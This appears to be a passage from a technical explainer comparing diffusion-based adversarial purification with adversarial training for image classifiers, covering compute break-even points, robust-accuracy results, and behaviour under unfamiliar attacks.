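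Two purifiers from 2025, FreqPure and the attention mask of *Divide and Conquer*, have reported robust accuracy of about 60% with a ResNet-50, which would match the top of the ImageNet ranking. Neither paper tested an attack aimed at its own purifier's particular weakness, so these results are much less certain than those of the deterministic classifiers.

### When does adversarial training become cheaper?

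Adversarial training takes a lot of computation up front, and afterwards each image needs a single pass through the classifier. A purifier can often use a downloaded diffusion model and an existing classifier, so it needs almost no computation up front, but it adds computation to every image.

Let T be the extra computation for training, and let c_p and c_a be the computation per image for the purified system and the adversarially trained classifier. After N images the totals are N · c_p and T + N · c_a. They are equal at

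N = T / (c_p − c_a)

Above this number of images, adversarial training takes less total compute than purification. If the adversarially trained classifier uses at least as much compute per image as the purified system, its total stays higher however many images are classified.

T depends mainly on the attacks that training has to run. Each attack iteration costs about as much as three forward passes, and updating the classifier takes another three. With ten iterations, each training image costs 33 forward passes, compared with three in ordinary training. If training processes 100 million images in total, for example 50 million generated images twice each, a WideResNet-28-10 needs

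100 million × 33 × 5.2 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹

multiply-adds. DiffPure's 100 evaluations take 1.8 × 10¹² per image, so the break-even point is about 9.5 million images. The table repeats the calculation for other purifiers, always with a WideResNet-28-10 behind the purifier, and for the much larger classifier at the top of the ranking. With the WideResNet-28-10, five-step purification takes about 95 billion multiply-adds per image. The table assumes the same number of training images and attack iterations for both adversarially trained classifiers.

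| Purifier, CIFAR-10 | Break-even with adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 | Break-even with adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rounds, ten draws | 200,000 images | 2.1 million images |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | 9.5 million | 100 million |
| Five DDIM steps | 190 million | 4.2 billion |
| One DDIM step | 950 million | never |

Faster samplers therefore greatly reduce the computation needed for purification. Five-step purification requires less total computation for the first 190 million images, more than many systems will ever process. A one-step purifier with a small classifier needs less arithmetic per image than the WideResNet-94-16 alone. But these purifiers are also much less robust, so the break-even point compares the computation needed for different levels of robustness.

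Generating 50 million training images with the 35-evaluation EDM sampler and a network as large as DiffPure's would take about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ multiply-adds, nearly twice as many as the adversarial training itself. DiffPure could purify 17.5 million images with that much computation. Counting it would raise DiffPure's break-even point with the smaller classifier to 27 million images. A defender who can download generated images avoids this computation.

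On ImageNet the break-even point comes much sooner because DiffPure needs about 165 trillion multiply-adds per photograph. Suppose adversarial training starts from an ordinary pretrained classifier, goes through the 1.28 million training images 300 times and uses two attack iterations. With ConvNeXt-T, at about 4.5 billion multiply-adds per pass, this takes as much computation as purifying 94,000 photographs. With Swin-L, at about 35 billion, it takes as much as purifying 730,000. A service with 100 million uploads a day would reach either number within minutes.

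A similar calculation can use measured times instead of operation counts. At the speeds Nguyen and colleagues report for an H100, 1,000 GPU-hours is enough to purify 3.3 million photographs with NADD, 870,000 with 100 steps of DiffPure, or 77,000 with one draw of the eight-round scheme. If adversarial training takes 1,000 GPU-hours more than using an existing classifier, these numbers are the break-even points for a defender who purifies images one at a time. Batching would raise them.

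For the standard benchmark classes, a defender may not need to do the extra training, because RobustBench offers most of its ranked classifiers for download. Adversarial training then takes less compute than purification from the first image. But a company with 20 classifiers would have to adversarially train each one and retrain it whenever its classes change, while one purifier could serve them all.

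If no diffusion model exists for the kind of image in question, the compute needed to train one also has to be counted. Training a network like DiffPure's ImageNet model takes about 3,300 billion multiply-adds per training image, around 80 times as much as the adversarial training of ConvNeXt-T described above. For small images, training the diffusion network takes less compute, at 54 billion multiply-adds per image compared with 172 billion for an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10. Diffusion training can also use unlabelled images.

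### What else could the extra computation buy?

The 2022 study *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* re-evaluated nine defences that use extra computation at inference to adapt the input or the classifier for each image, and compared them with static classifiers. None improved robustness significantly, and some made the underlying classifier less robust while slowing it down.

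The study predates the detailed evaluations of DiffPure, and its conclusion doesn't fully carry over. DiffPure's robust accuracy of roughly 46% at 8/255 is an improvement over an ordinary classifier, which has almost no robust accuracy, but not over a static classifier trained for robustness.

Lee and Kim found the same kind of failure in SODEF, a defence that solves a differential equation during inference so that the classifier's internal features settle at a stable point. The underlying classifier had 53.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but with full gradients it fell to 49.28%, below that of the classifier alone.

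A fair comparison would also let the static classifier use as much compute as the purifier. DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 uses as much arithmetic per image as 34 passes through the WideResNet-94-16. One way to use that much compute is to run a larger network. In RobustBench, going from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 multiplies the arithmetic by 7.5 and adds 2.7 points of robust accuracy in the 2021 work and 3.4 in the 2023 work. The two classifiers from Bartoldson and colleagues differ by a factor of 4.6 in arithmetic and 2.1 points in robust accuracy.

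Each doubling of network size has therefore added about one point. At that rate, a network 34 times as large as the current leader would gain about 5 points and approach 79%. This is a long extrapolation, and gains usually shrink at some point. Training such a network would also take at least 34 times as much computation.

A smaller part of the budget could restore clean accuracy. MixedNUTS mixes the predictions of a highly accurate ordinary classifier and a robust one, without further training. On CIFAR-10 it has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, so it is more accurate on clean images than the undefended WideResNet-28-10 in these comparisons. On CIFAR-100 it has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. The top entry in that ranking has less than a point more robust accuracy and 8 points less clean accuracy.

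Static add-ons need the same scrutiny as purifiers. MeanSparse is meant to make an already robust classifier more robust by modifying its internal activations. RobustBench now lists six versions of it across four benchmarks, and each is 0.3 to 2.1 points less robust than what appears to be the same classifier without the modification.

### Combining the two defences

An adversarially trained classifier doesn't seem to benefit from a purifier. Nie and colleagues found higher robust accuracy when they put DiffPure in front of one, but they used adjoint gradients in their attack. Lee and Kim repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with PGD+EOT and gradients through a five-step purifier. The TRADES classifier in the table was trained to balance clean accuracy against robustness.

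| Adversarially trained classifier | No purifier | t* = 0.1 | t* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

The stronger classifier loses 16 points at the higher noise level and ends up barely ahead of the weaker one. An ordinary classifier behind the same kind of purifier scored 50.43%, so the choice of classifier makes little difference at t* = 0.2. Plausibly, the attack makes the purifier produce a convincing image of the wrong class, which a robust classifier would label the same way an ordinary one does.

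This also means a defender can't add a purifier to a robust classifier as a harmless precaution. Training the classifier on purified images might reduce the damage, but neither group tested that.

### Unknown attacks and classifiers that can't be changed

Purification has its clearest advantage when the attack differs from those used in training. In 2022, Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure at t* = 0.125 with several adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10. They used AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 1, and StAdv, which shifts parts of the image slightly. PAT aims to cover many attack types by training against perturbations limited by an estimate of how visible they are.

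| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Trained against ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Trained against StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| PAT | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

Each specialised classifier fails against at least one attack it wasn't trained on, while DiffPure doesn't fail as badly against any of the attacks tested. However, DiffPure's scores are too high because they were measured using the same adjoint gradients that overstated its ℓ∞ robustness in other tests.

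On the WideResNet-28-10, better gradients lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy by 24 points. With the same drop on all three attacks, DiffPure would score about 46% against ℓ∞, 47% against ℓ2 and 31% against StAdv. It would roughly match the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 specialists on the attacks they were trained against, and fall well behind the StAdv specialist on StAdv. But its worst score would still be far above each specialist's worst score and about equal to PAT's.

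The right correction probably differs between attacks. Against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, Lee and Kim's re-evaluation gave almost the same result as the original (79.45% and 78.58%). For StAdv, the error could be smaller or larger than 24 points. The competing classifiers in the table are also from 2021, and the strongest current ones may generalise better to unfamiliar attacks.

Adversarial training can also make a classifier worse at handling changes that no attacker made. In a RobustBench demonstration on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary classifier scored 74.4%, while three classifiers trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. But adversarial training can improve average accuracy across many kinds of corruption. One classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks averages 82.82%, compared with 73.46% for the ordinary one. DiffPure has a weakness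 with unfamiliar colours, similar to the one these classifiers have with fog.

A defender may also be unable to retrain the classifier. A hospital might buy one as a sealed product, or a company might use one through a cloud service that returns only a label. Adversarial training requires the classifier's weights and usually its training data, while a purifier only requires access to the image before it is classified. If the hospital checks 1,000 scans a day, even DiffPure, at six seconds per image on an H100, would use less than two hours of GPU time. The hospital would also need a diffusion model trained on similar scans, which is harder to obtain than the GPU time.
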